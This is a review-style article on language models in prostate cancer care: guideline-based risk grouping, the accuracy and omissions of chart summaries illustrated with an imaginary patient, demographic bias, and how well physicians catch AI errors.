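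CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Prostate Cancer Guideline Interpretation Shows Scaling Feasibility* (2026) describes a study, mainly about genetic testing, at a US community oncology practice. The researchers gave a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, a similar task. It used the NCCN text and structured data to work out each man's risk category, and it agreed with manual review for 92% of men in the 2024 charts and 100% in the 2025 charts.

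The listed inputs were age, PSA, stage, Gleason score and Grade Group. They did not include core counts, which are needed to subdivide some intermediate-risk men under the NCCN criteria. The practice's patients had advanced prostate cancer, so few of them may have needed that step. The 100% result is good evidence that a current type of model can apply written rules to tidy data, but it probably does not hold for a man with Grade Group 2 disease and about half his cores positive.

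Giving a language model guideline text may matter more than training it on medical data. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with a colorectal cancer board more often than MedGemma, a specialised medical model, without guidelines. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unequal because both the model and its access to guidelines differed.

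### GPT-5 and its expert raters

Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on two tasks in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*. Without web search, GPT-5 correctly answered 92.8% of the questions on a 2021 US examination for trainee radiation oncologists, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4 and 62.1% for GPT-3.5.

The other task is closer to clinical work. Two physicians wrote short case descriptions from the records of 60 patients treated in 2025, ten of whom had prostate cancer. GPT-5 proposed a single plan for each patient, and four senior radiation oncologists rated the plans, which averaged 3.24 out of 4 for correctness and 3.59 for completeness.

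One case was a 52-year-old man with stage T1c disease, a Gleason score of 4 + 3 and a PSA of 10.8. GPT-5 proposed 60 Gy in 20 sessions, four to six months of ADT and no radiation to the pelvic nodes. The AUA/ASTRO guideline gives the same advice on ADT and nodes for unfavourable intermediate-risk disease. The man had already started hormone injections, and GPT-5 advised stopping them if he had been on them for more than six months.

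The model's results on prostate cases were among its best. In their preprint, Dinc and colleagues report average correctness scores of 3.83 for intermediate-risk disease and 3.67 for recurrence after surgery, and no fabrications were flagged in either group. The ten prostate cases were spread over several situations, so each average covers only a handful of patients.

The raters' disagreement limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. Their agreement on correctness was 0.083, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They flagged a fabrication in 24 of the 60 cases, but only one of the four raters did so in each. In those cases, either that rater was mistaken or the other three missed a fabrication. Dinç and colleagues call fabrications rare, which is fair if a majority has to agree. But a fabrication that only one expert in four notices would be a serious problem in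 a clinic where one person reviews each plan.

In *Can Large Language Models Think Like Radiation Oncologists?* (Akkus Yildirim, Uysal and colleagues, 2026), two radiation oncologists rated the answers of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to twelve invented prostate cancer cases. The models did not differ significantly on choice of treatment, treatment planning, side effects or expected response, but DeepSeek and Copilot did worse at predicting survival. Twelve cases rated on a three-point scale could reveal only a large difference, so this is weak evidence that the choice of model does not matter.

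### Tests of 2026 models

The largest recent test, which covers all cancers, found much weaker performance. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned NCCN guidelines into 1,586 decision points and tested nine models on them, most released between December 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 37.2% of its answers fully correct, compared with 30.2% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 35.7% of the questions, no model gave a fully correct answer.

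These scores are much lower than the 93% in Basel, but the tests rewarded different behaviour. In about 84% of Zhang and colleagues' questions, the expected answer was to ask for more information before choosing a treatment, so a model that immediately named a sensible, permitted treatment would fail. The scoring was also strict. A program compared the wording of each answer with the expected one, and "partly correct" did not count. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the program's verdicts in a sample, so strictness alone is unlikely to explain the low scores.

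If a prostate cancer patient's record lacks a rectal examination or a core count, a model should ask for it. On questions where a fact was missing, the best model got only 24.1% fully right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to an action too early in about 21% of all guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning for decisiveness, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

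Repeating the same questions can also change the models' answers and their ranking. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested four models on 107 liver, bile duct and pancreas cases, then repeated the queries three times. In the first round, GPT-4o agreed with the tumour board most often (72.9%), ahead of GPT-5.2 (68.2%) and Gemini 3 Pro (67.3%). Averaged over all four rounds, Gemini 3 Pro led with 72.4% and GPT-4o fell to 64.3%.

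*Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* reports that ChatGPT-5 gave fully reproducible advice in only 37.2% of 242 gynaecological cancer cases. The choice of drug treatment varied most often, but advice on radiotherapy also varied.

Neither tumour-board study included prostate cancer, which has more orderly guidelines than many other cancers, and stronger models have been released since. Still, these results support using fixed code for a step as mechanical as risk grouping.

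### Gaps in the rules

In *A hybrid decision support system using rule-based and AI methods*, Domingues describes OnCATs, a system that uses 1,236 rules from 23 guidelines and contains no language model. OnCATs shows the rules behind each recommendation and the guideline each rule came from, so a doctor can trace a mistake to its source.

Domingues tested the system on ten published case reports, and it assigned the right risk group to all ten men. The test was easier than this result suggests, because OnCATs does not divide intermediate risk into favourable and unfavourable, the step where core counts cause problems.

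The treatment results are contradictory. The abstract reports 80% agreement with the treatment each man received, but the results section reports that OnCATs passed in four cases and failed in six. The case-by-case table supports the lower figure. OnCATs suggested an average of 4.4 options per man, but these included the actual treatment for only four men.

Yet in three of the six failures, the man had received ADT alone, which Domingues notes the guidelines do not recommend for such patients, so the treatment was arguably wrong rather than the system. Another failure was more clearly the system's error. Using a crude method based on age and four levels of health, it estimated that a 59-year-old man had about five years to live and therefore ruled out surgery, which was the treatment he had received.

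A language model can also write the rules as code. Gabriel, Antonoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Code a Decision-Making Aid*, gave ChatGPT 4.0 their English hospital's criteria for brachytherapy, and it produced a calculator that runs in a web browser. The calculator matched the decision of the specialists' meeting for each of 40 consecutive patients.

That perfect score is hard to reconcile with the written criteria. They cover PSAs below and above 15 but not exactly 15, which one patient had. They permit two different treatments for some men with Gleason 3 + 4 and few positive cores. They do not cover Gleason 3 + 4 with at least half the cores positive, unless the PSA or stage is high. Seven patients were in this uncovered group. Under the criteria, brachytherapy is unsuitable in any case they do not cover, so a literal reading would have ruled it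 out for all seven, but the calculator and the meeting both recommended it for all of them. Six were to have six months of ADT, while the seventh, who had the lowest PSA of the seven, was to have two to three years.

These may have been good decisions, but they did not come from the rules as written. Either a person or the model must have filled the gaps, and Gabriel and colleagues do not explain how. The calculator also recommended seed implants for two men with no PSA entered, although the criteria require a PSA below 15. The doctors at the meeting may have known those values, but a calculator that treats a missing PSA as meeting the requirement will eventually do so for a man whose PSA is 30.

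### When several treatments are right

Much of the disagreement in these studies comes from treating one permitted option as the only correct answer. For a man with favourable intermediate-risk cancer, Eastham and colleagues recommend discussing surveillance, surgery and radiotherapy. They list four forms of radiotherapy as equivalent: moderately hypofractionated external beam treatment, ultra-hypofractionated external beam treatment, a permanent seed implant and a temporary implant. If a tumour board and a model each picked one of these six acceptable plans at random, they would agree one time in six, even though both followed the guideline.

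The score also depends on how finely researchers divide the treatments. A recommendation of "radiotherapy" will match a board's decision far more often than "60 Gy in 20 sessions". A model can also raise its score by listing all six plans, since that list always contains the board's choice.

Patients' preferences also make recommendations harder to judge. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model recommended treatment for a man with low-risk cancer who had asked for it. Some raters considered this overtreatment because surveillance would also have followed the guidelines, while others accepted it because of his request. Both views are defensible, so an answer key could not settle the disagreement.

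Life expectancy can also change the permitted options. Eastham and colleagues recommend offering surgery or radiotherapy with ADT to high-risk men expected to live more than ten years, while the NCCN table in Shimabukuro and colleagues allows observation for some men with a much shorter life expectancy. A model needs information about a man's other illnesses to determine which recommendation applies.

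Evaluations would be more informative if they counted harmful errors separately from differences of preference. Researchers could record whether a model left out a permitted option, included one that the guideline advises against, or made a recommendation without a necessary fact. For the 66-year-old man with favourable intermediate-risk disease in the earlier sections, leaving out surveillance and adding routine ADT are both errors, but choosing 20 sessions over five is a difference of preference.

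### When the guideline text is old or wrong

Retrieval bases a model's answer on a document, so the answer can only be as good as that document. For a man with Gleason 8, a PSA of 15 and a T3 tumour that his doctor can feel, the 2026 AUA/ASTRO guideline recommends radiotherapy with ADT plus two years of abiraterone. The AUA's *Guideline Amendment Summary* (2026) lists this recommendation as new. A system that still held the 2022 text would leave out abiraterone, and a reviewer who checked its answer against the retrieved passage would find that the two agreed.

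The amendment also renumbered the recommendations, so a model's citation needs the year as well as the statement number. Statement 15 advised against ablation (destroying prostate tissue with heat, cold or other energy) in high-risk men outside a trial in the 2022 edition, but in the 2026 edition it recommends a choice between surgery and radiotherapy with ADT.

As mentioned earlier, the current edition misprints the PSA threshold for abiraterone as 40 ng/dL instead of 40 ng/mL, an error that updating will not fix. The printed figure equals 0.4 ng/mL, and almost every man with newly diagnosed prostate cancer has a PSA above that. The recommendation is based on the STAMPEDE trials, whose entry criterion was a PSA of at least 40 ng/mL, according to UroToday's *ASCO 2026* (2026).

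Taken literally, the misprint would make almost any man with Gleason 8 or a T3 tumour eligible for abiraterone, because his PSA would automatically count as the second required feature. For example, a man with Gleason 8, a PSA of 7 and a T1c tumour should have 18 to 36 months of ADT, but the literal reading would add two years of abiraterone and prednisone.

The AUA does not appear to have corrected the mistake. Its web page for the guideline by Eastham and colleagues showed no correction notice in late November 2026. The discussion section of the full guideline uses ng/mL, which could alert a careful reader or a model that retrieved both passages. An uncorrected proof of the shorter journal article by Eastham and colleagues, from April 2026, has ng/dL in both places, so a system with only that version would find no inconsistency between them.

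The two versions also appear to differ on the high-risk threshold. The full guideline sets it at a PSA above 20, which leaves a man with a PSA of exactly 20 in the gap described earlier. The journal proof sets it at 20 or above, which makes him high risk. Two hospitals could therefore both cite the 2026 guideline and give the same man different advice on ADT.

The unit error would affect each design differently. A model answering alone might have learned the right threshold from the trial reports, while one instructed to follow the supplied text might repeat the wrong one. Fixed rules would happen to give the right result if the code ignored units and compared the PSA number with 40, but if it converted 40 ng/dL to 0.4 ng/mL, the result would be wrong for every patient affected by the error. Testing the system on a few invented patients, including the man with Gleason 8 and a PSA of 7, would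 expose the problem before it affected a real patient.

Licensing can make it harder to keep the guideline text current. The AUA's website terms prohibit users from uploading its content to outside applications, including language models, and require a licence for uses beyond those they permit. A doctor who pastes the risk table into a public chatbot is probably breaking these terms. A hospital that wants to build retrieval on the guideline should therefore first get permission that covers later amendments.

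## How errors enter when a general model summarises the whole record

Fixed rules give the right risk group only if the grade entered is right, and a full record may contain more than one grade. When a general language model condenses the record into a paragraph, it has to use one of them, and the reader may never learn that there was another.

An imaginary man of 70 is about to see a radiation oncologist. His chart contains these documents, all from 2026:

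| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Laboratory result | PSA 11.8 ng/mL |
| 10 February | First pathology report, on a biopsy of 3 February | Gleason 4 + 3 = 7, 5 of 12 cores positive |
| 12 February | Urology letter | Gleason 4 + 3; prostate feels normal, stage T1c |
| 20 February | PSMA PET report | Faint uptake in one rib, "probably benign, metastasis not excluded"; no other sign of spread |
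| 24 February | Specialist review of the same slides, scanned in from another hospital | Gleason 4 + 4 = 8 |
| 3 March | Urology note | Gleason 4 + 3; first ADT injection |
| 1 June | Laboratory result | PSA 0.9 ng/mL |
| 5 June | Referral to radiation oncology | Gleason 4 + 3, PSA 0.9 |

The specialist review raised his cancer from Grade Group 3 to Grade Group 4, but the urologist's later notes still carry the old grade.

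### A fluent summary with the wrong grade

A model given this chart might write:

> A 70-year-old man has unfavourable intermediate-risk prostate cancer. Pathology from 24 February 2026 showed Gleason 4 + 3 = 7 in 5 of 12 cores. The prostate feels normal (T1c) and PSA is 0.9 ng/mL. PSMA PET showed no metastases. The guideline advises 4 to 6 months of ADT with radiotherapy.

Every clinical value in this paragraph appears somewhere in the chart, so a reader checking for invented numbers would find none. The reader would have to trace each statement to its source to find the errors.

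| Statement | Source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable intermediate risk | Worked out from Gleason 4 + 3 | Gleason 4 + 4 makes him high risk |
| Pathology of 24 February, Gleason 4 + 3 | Date from the specialist review, grade from the first report | Two reports merged; the review's own grade is missing |
| 5 of 12 cores | First pathology report | None |
| T1c | Urology letter | None |
| PSA 0.9 | Laboratory result of 1 June | Three months after ADT began; the injection and the earlier 11.8 are missing |
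| No metastases | PSMA PET report | The radiologist's doubt about the rib is missing |
| 4 to 6 months of ADT | Guideline advice for unfavourable intermediate risk | The advice for high risk is 18 to 36 months |

The man had his first injection on 3 March. If he followed the advice in the summary, he would finish ADT between July and September 2026 and would seem to be more than halfway through at his June appointment. If he followed the advice for Gleason 4 + 4, he would finish between September 2027 and March 2029, and radiation to the pelvic lymph nodes would also become an option.

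The wrong PSA does not change his risk group, because Grade Group 4 alone makes him high risk. Omitting the uncertainty about the rib uptake could matter more. If the uptake is a metastasis, a plan for localised disease may be entirely wrong.

### Copied notes and silent choices

Five documents give a Gleason grade, but they contain only two readings of the slides, because the letter, the note and the referral all repeat the 4 + 3 from the first pathology report. The specialist's review, which gives 4 + 4, would normally outweigh the first reading, and an oncologist who isn't sure can call the pathologists. Choosing the grade that appears in the most documents, or the one in the newest document, would wrongly give 4 + 3.

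A model can weigh the two readings only if it receives both. The first version of the Mayo Clinic's visit-summary tool could not read records from other hospitals, so it might have missed this review.

None of the studies below measured how often a model picks one of two conflicting reports without flagging the conflict. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested the related problem of whether an unsupported statement in a record reappears in later summaries. In the hospital records of 300 patients, one model inserted a possible diagnosis that the record did not support, and a second model then summarised the stay. The main model tested, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, repeated 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

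The summaries nearly always kept the word "possible" or a similar qualifier, but even a possibility can lead to a test. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the additions to be unsupported. Seven of these reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of them were likely to cause unnecessary investigation or a change in care. Standard scores of summary quality barely changed.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues padded records with AI summaries of earlier notes. When the padding made up half of a record, the next summary's accuracy rating was about half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than with the same amount of text copied from human notes. This difference is modest, roughly half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. The copied text did little harm to the summaries, but Liu and colleagues had not put errors into it, so the result is weak evidence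 about the effect of copying an outdated grade.

Filing the wrong summary in the imaginary man's chart would make his problem worse. The next model's input would include a fifth document with Gleason 4 + 3, and the summary appears to date that grade to 24 February, the day of the review that overturned it.

### How often summaries omit or invent facts

Most measurements come from general hospital care. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on Epic's summary tool after trying it. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at the time. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes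 a ten-week pilot on a hospital ward. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that software had flagged in 25 summaries of hospital stays.

| Study | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Kahl and colleagues | 46 comments on 147 summaries | 5 comments, including other factual errors |
| Stanford | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries |
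| *OmitEHR* | 24 of 25 summaries | – |

Omissions outnumbered fabrications wherever researchers counted both. The omission rates differ so much partly because people looked for omissions in different ways. The Stanford physicians reported what they noticed while working. The *OmitEHR* clinicians were given ten candidate omissions for each summary, which makes an omission much easier to spot. They often disagreed about which omissions mattered. Of the 250 candidates, 141 were considered clinically meaningful by at least one clinician, but only 71 by both.

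The fabrication rates also need careful interpretation. In 15 instances, GPT-4 filled in words that had been redacted from the emergency notes, which would not happen with an ordinary chart. In another 11, it invented details of follow-up appointments, an error that could occur with any chart. The Stanford tool used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a separate step to check for hallucinations, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Both probably helped keep its fabrication rate low.

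Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence than per summary. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained a hallucination. If errors fell independently at that rate, a summary of 30 sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

Some omissions happen because the model never receives the document. Epic's tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), and one physician complained that this left room for just two notes. Current models can take in far more, but a larger limit alone doesn't fix the other omissions the physicians found, in which the summary left out facts from notes the tool had received.

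In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found errors in both the doctors' summaries and the AI's. One AI summary correctly reported a higher dose of a diabetes drug but said the increase was due to worsening control. The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. A similar mistake in the imaginary man's summary would present his PSA of 0.9 as a sign of mild disease instead of an effect of ADT.

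### Evidence from cancer records

There is less research on cancer summaries. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, studied their own company's app, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarises symptoms, medication and other data that patients enter. Clinicians at a London hospital rated the summaries highly overall, but gave some of their lowest ratings for outdated information, because the summaries didn't make clear what period they covered. Another model marked down 23 of 103 summaries for faithfulness, and when the team read those 23, they found errors that included confused dates and invented values. The summaries drew on app data, so the study doesn't show how the model would handle years of hospital notes.

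A larger study, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used real hospital records but asked for clinical decisions. It tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, a cancer behind the nose that doctors treat mainly with radiotherapy. The type of failure depended on the stage of care. The models omitted 30.4% of the required decisions and got 1.0% wrong when planning follow-up, but omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong when staging the cancer.

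GPT-5.1 had the lowest overall omission rate, 5.2%, but still made errors in 29.4% of staging decisions. Unsupported claims were more common later in the patient's care, when the record is longer and the facts are more scattered. For the typical model, 7.5% of answers about diagnosis contained at least one unsupported claim, compared with 50.6% of answers about follow-up.

### Three chatbots on radiation oncology tasks

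*What matters when generative artificial intelligence enters the clinic* (Ehsan, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a radiation oncologist's own work. It tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on four tasks based on real patients, with identifying details changed: a letter asking an insurer to cover treatment, a summary of a radiology report, a plain-language summary of a consultation note, and a treatment decision for cancer that had spread to the spine.

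Two radiation oncologists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures, first separately and then by consensus. They knew which chatbot had written each answer. They ran the test in August 2024 and again in March 2025, after all three chatbots had changed. These are some of the later scores:

| Task and measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summary: completeness | 5 | 5 | 5 |
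| Radiology summary: accuracy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Consultation summary: completeness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Consultation summary: accuracy | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Insurance letter: citations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Treatment decision: completeness | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment decision: consistency without repeated questions | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The summaries were adequate, though Gemini's and Copilot's versions of the consultation note were too technical for patients. The insurance letters looked complete, but they scored 2 for citations, which means that all the references were invented or irrelevant. Copilot had scored 5 on that measure seven months earlier, so an update can make a tool worse at a particular task.

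The three chatbots did worst on the treatment decision. All of them began with general advice, and the oncologists had to ask a series of follow-up questions to get specifics. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that checking the answers cancelled out any time saved, which is plausible, but they give no timings. They also did not score whether the recommended treatment was right, because they had deliberately chosen a case with no single best answer.

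Each task had one case, and the chatbots are now well out of date. The good summary scores also came from an easier task than summarising a chart, because each summary had a single source document, with no second pathology report to conflict with the first.

### Wrong dates and lost uncertainty

A model that combines documents has to put events in order, and it sometimes gets the order wrong. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* found events in the wrong sequence in 2 of 31 summaries of calls about heart attacks. Several times, the model also reported a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. In prostate cancer, the equivalent error would be to read "plan to start ADT" as the start of ADT. A PSA taken before the first injection would then look like one taken during treatment, and a reader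 might wrongly reject it as the baseline.

In *TrajOnco* (2026), reviewers checked 113 cancer-related events that a system of language models had extracted from patients' records. Five had the wrong timing and six the wrong interpretation. In some of those six, the system read an ambiguous finding as a sign of progression. In the nasopharyngeal cancer study, models showed the same tendency in staging, treating nonspecific lymph nodes as metastatic.

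The imaginary man's summary makes the opposite error, turning "metastasis not excluded" into "no metastases". Both errors are hard to spot because the sentence in the summary is shorter and clearer than the original. Changing one word can be enough to create an error. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, a physician noticed that the summary had changed a cardiologist's description of a narrowed heart valve from "severe" to "moderate".

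### False details in the request

The person writing the prompt can also introduce an error. Suppose the oncologist has read only the referral and types, "Summarise this man with intermediate-risk prostate cancer." That wording adds a fifth statement that supports the old grade.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one false detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, in each of 300 medical prompts. Six chatbots accepted and elaborated on the false detail 50% to 82% of the time, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Adding a one-line caution to the prompt lowered the rate. The oncologist's mistaken label, "intermediate risk", is a real category, so it looks less suspicious than a made-up test, but the chart contains the evidence against it.

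Bad suggestions seem to affect newer models less. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on difficult published cases, along with a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than without the list. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

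Including the clinician's opinion in the prompt can help, because a good list raised the models' performance by 20.4 points. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was unsure, the models recovered much of the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good input. For a summary, though, an oncologist gains little by suggesting a risk group, and asking for every recorded grade with its date and source is safer.

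In the nasopharyngeal cancer study, broad requests led to lower decision quality than focused requests in all 30 models. More detailed, checklist-style requests raised decision quality in 28 models, but also made answers less faithful to the record in 28 models. That is another reason to allow "not recorded" as an answer.

### Race and income

A patient's race or income can change a model's advice even when the medical facts stay the same. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes a test of this by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as high earners.

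Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI has released several models since then, so the result may not hold for its current ones.

*Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* tested GPT-4o in the role of an insurer deciding on surgery for invented patients with tongue cancer. The model more often approved reconstruction with forearm tissue for patients who were younger, white or Asian, or better off, and more often refused it to older, Black, Hispanic or poorer patients, recommending a simpler skin graft instead. The researchers had not trained the model for this task.

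None of these tests involved ADT or prostate radiotherapy. A clinic could run its own test by changing only the race, income or insurance in the imaginary man's chart and submitting each version several times to allow for normal variation in the answers. It should compare what the summaries leave out as well as what they recommend, since a man can't discuss an option that his oncologist never sees.

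### Errors in tests and harm to patients

Nearly all of these results concern either errors made in tests or ratings of potential harm. Reviewers of the GPT-4 emergency summaries rated the average potential for harm as low, despite the high error rates. Lopez and colleagues counted how often models repeated dangerous suggestions, but the cases were simulated and nobody acted on the answers.

The Stanford pilot is closer to ordinary care, because 11 physicians received the drafts for their own patients. They reported no severe harm, but one physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm. The summary correctly described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already completed the treatment course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection from an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk.

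A ten-week pilot on a 24-bed ward could reveal a wrong antibiotic, but not the consequences of stopping ADT a year too early, because a recurrence might take years to appear. The physicians could also edit or ignore the drafts, so the result applies to the tool and its users together.

### A summary that shows the conflict

A safer summary of the imaginary man's chart would be:

> Two readings of the biopsy of 3 February 2026 conflict. The first report (10 February) gave Gleason 4 + 3, Grade Group 3, but a specialist review of the same slides (24 February) gave Gleason 4 + 4, Grade Group 4. Later notes repeat 4 + 3 without mentioning the review. The grade affects treatment because 4 + 3 means unfavourable intermediate risk and 4 to 6 months of ADT with radiotherapy, while 4 + 4 means high risk and 18 to 36 months of ADT. PSA was 11.8 ng/mL before treatment (12 January) and 0.9 ng/mL on 1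 June, after an ADT injection on 3 March. Clinical stage was T1c by rectal examination (12 February), and 5 of 12 cores were positive. PSMA PET (20 February) showed faint uptake in one rib, described as "probably benign, metastasis not excluded". No follow-up was found in these records. The decisions for the oncologist are which grade to use and whether the rib needs further imaging.

This version is longer, but it lets the oncologist see the disagreement and what depends on it. A model could produce it by first listing every Gleason score with the biopsy date, the report date and the pathologist. The biopsy date matters because grades from two separate biopsies may both be right, while two different grades for the same slides need an explanation. Fixed code can then run the risk rules with each grade and flag the conflict if the advice changes.

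Flagging every small discrepancy would make the important ones easy to miss. If both pathologists had found Grade Group 4 and differed only on how much of one core was cancer, a line at the end would be enough.

Once the oncologist has settled the grade, someone should correct it in the current notes and record why. Otherwise the next summary will start from the same four copies of Gleason 4 + 3.

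## Checking the output, and who answers for it

Guidance on clinical AI nearly always calls for a human to check the output, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that it rarely explains where to put the check or how to tell whether it works. For the 70-year-old man whose summary gave the wrong Gleason score, a working check would require his oncologist to open the specialist's review and find 4 + 4. Recent experiments give good reason to doubt that a busy doctor would do this every time.

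### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed the problems in two thirds of these drafts on average, and that only one doctor addressed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), they submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

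A miss rate that high removes most of the protection people expect from review. Suppose 5% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers miss one in ten of those errors, 0.5% of patients get a faulty message, compared with 3.3% if reviewers miss two thirds.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

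Experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

Showing the source of each answer is a common way to help doctors check a model's output, but it can also lead them to accept wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors a tool that ran on Llama-4 Scout and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each doctor answered a question alone, then saw the tool's answer and could change their own. When the doctor had been right and the tool was wrong, doctors kept their answer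 in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been the confusing ones. The result still matters for prostate summaries because an oncologist who clicked on "Gleason 4 + 3" in the 70-year-old's summary could land on a real pathology report containing those words. A checker also has to look for other pathology reports, which may give a different grade.

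A second reader also adds little if both readers fail on the same cases, which is the central argument of *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from an image model. The model showed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final answer matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the model, which suggests that blind trust doesn't explain most of the matches. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

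### When the advice helps

Refusing AI help would also leave some errors uncorrected. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the lung study, 477 wrong readings became right.

The benefit varies with the task and the doctor. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors using it scored higher on managing patients but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. A prostate specialist may therefore gain less than a colleague covering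 the clinic.

The largest studies come from primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, a partner in the study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no benefit.

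In that trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases. An earlier review of 1,469 records from the same network, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), identified harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, clinicians using the tool removed a risk that had been in their own first notes.

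Human review alone therefore does not make a tool safe. It works best when the reviewer can see the right answer and has a reason to look for it. This is mildly encouraging for risk grouping, because most of these experiments asked doctors to judge difficult cases, while checking a Gleason score only requires finding and reading every pathology report.

Warnings can prompt doctors to check a model's output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. Three other models produced the ratings, so a clinic could automate them. The ratings may help less in practice,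 because several models can misread the same ambiguous report.
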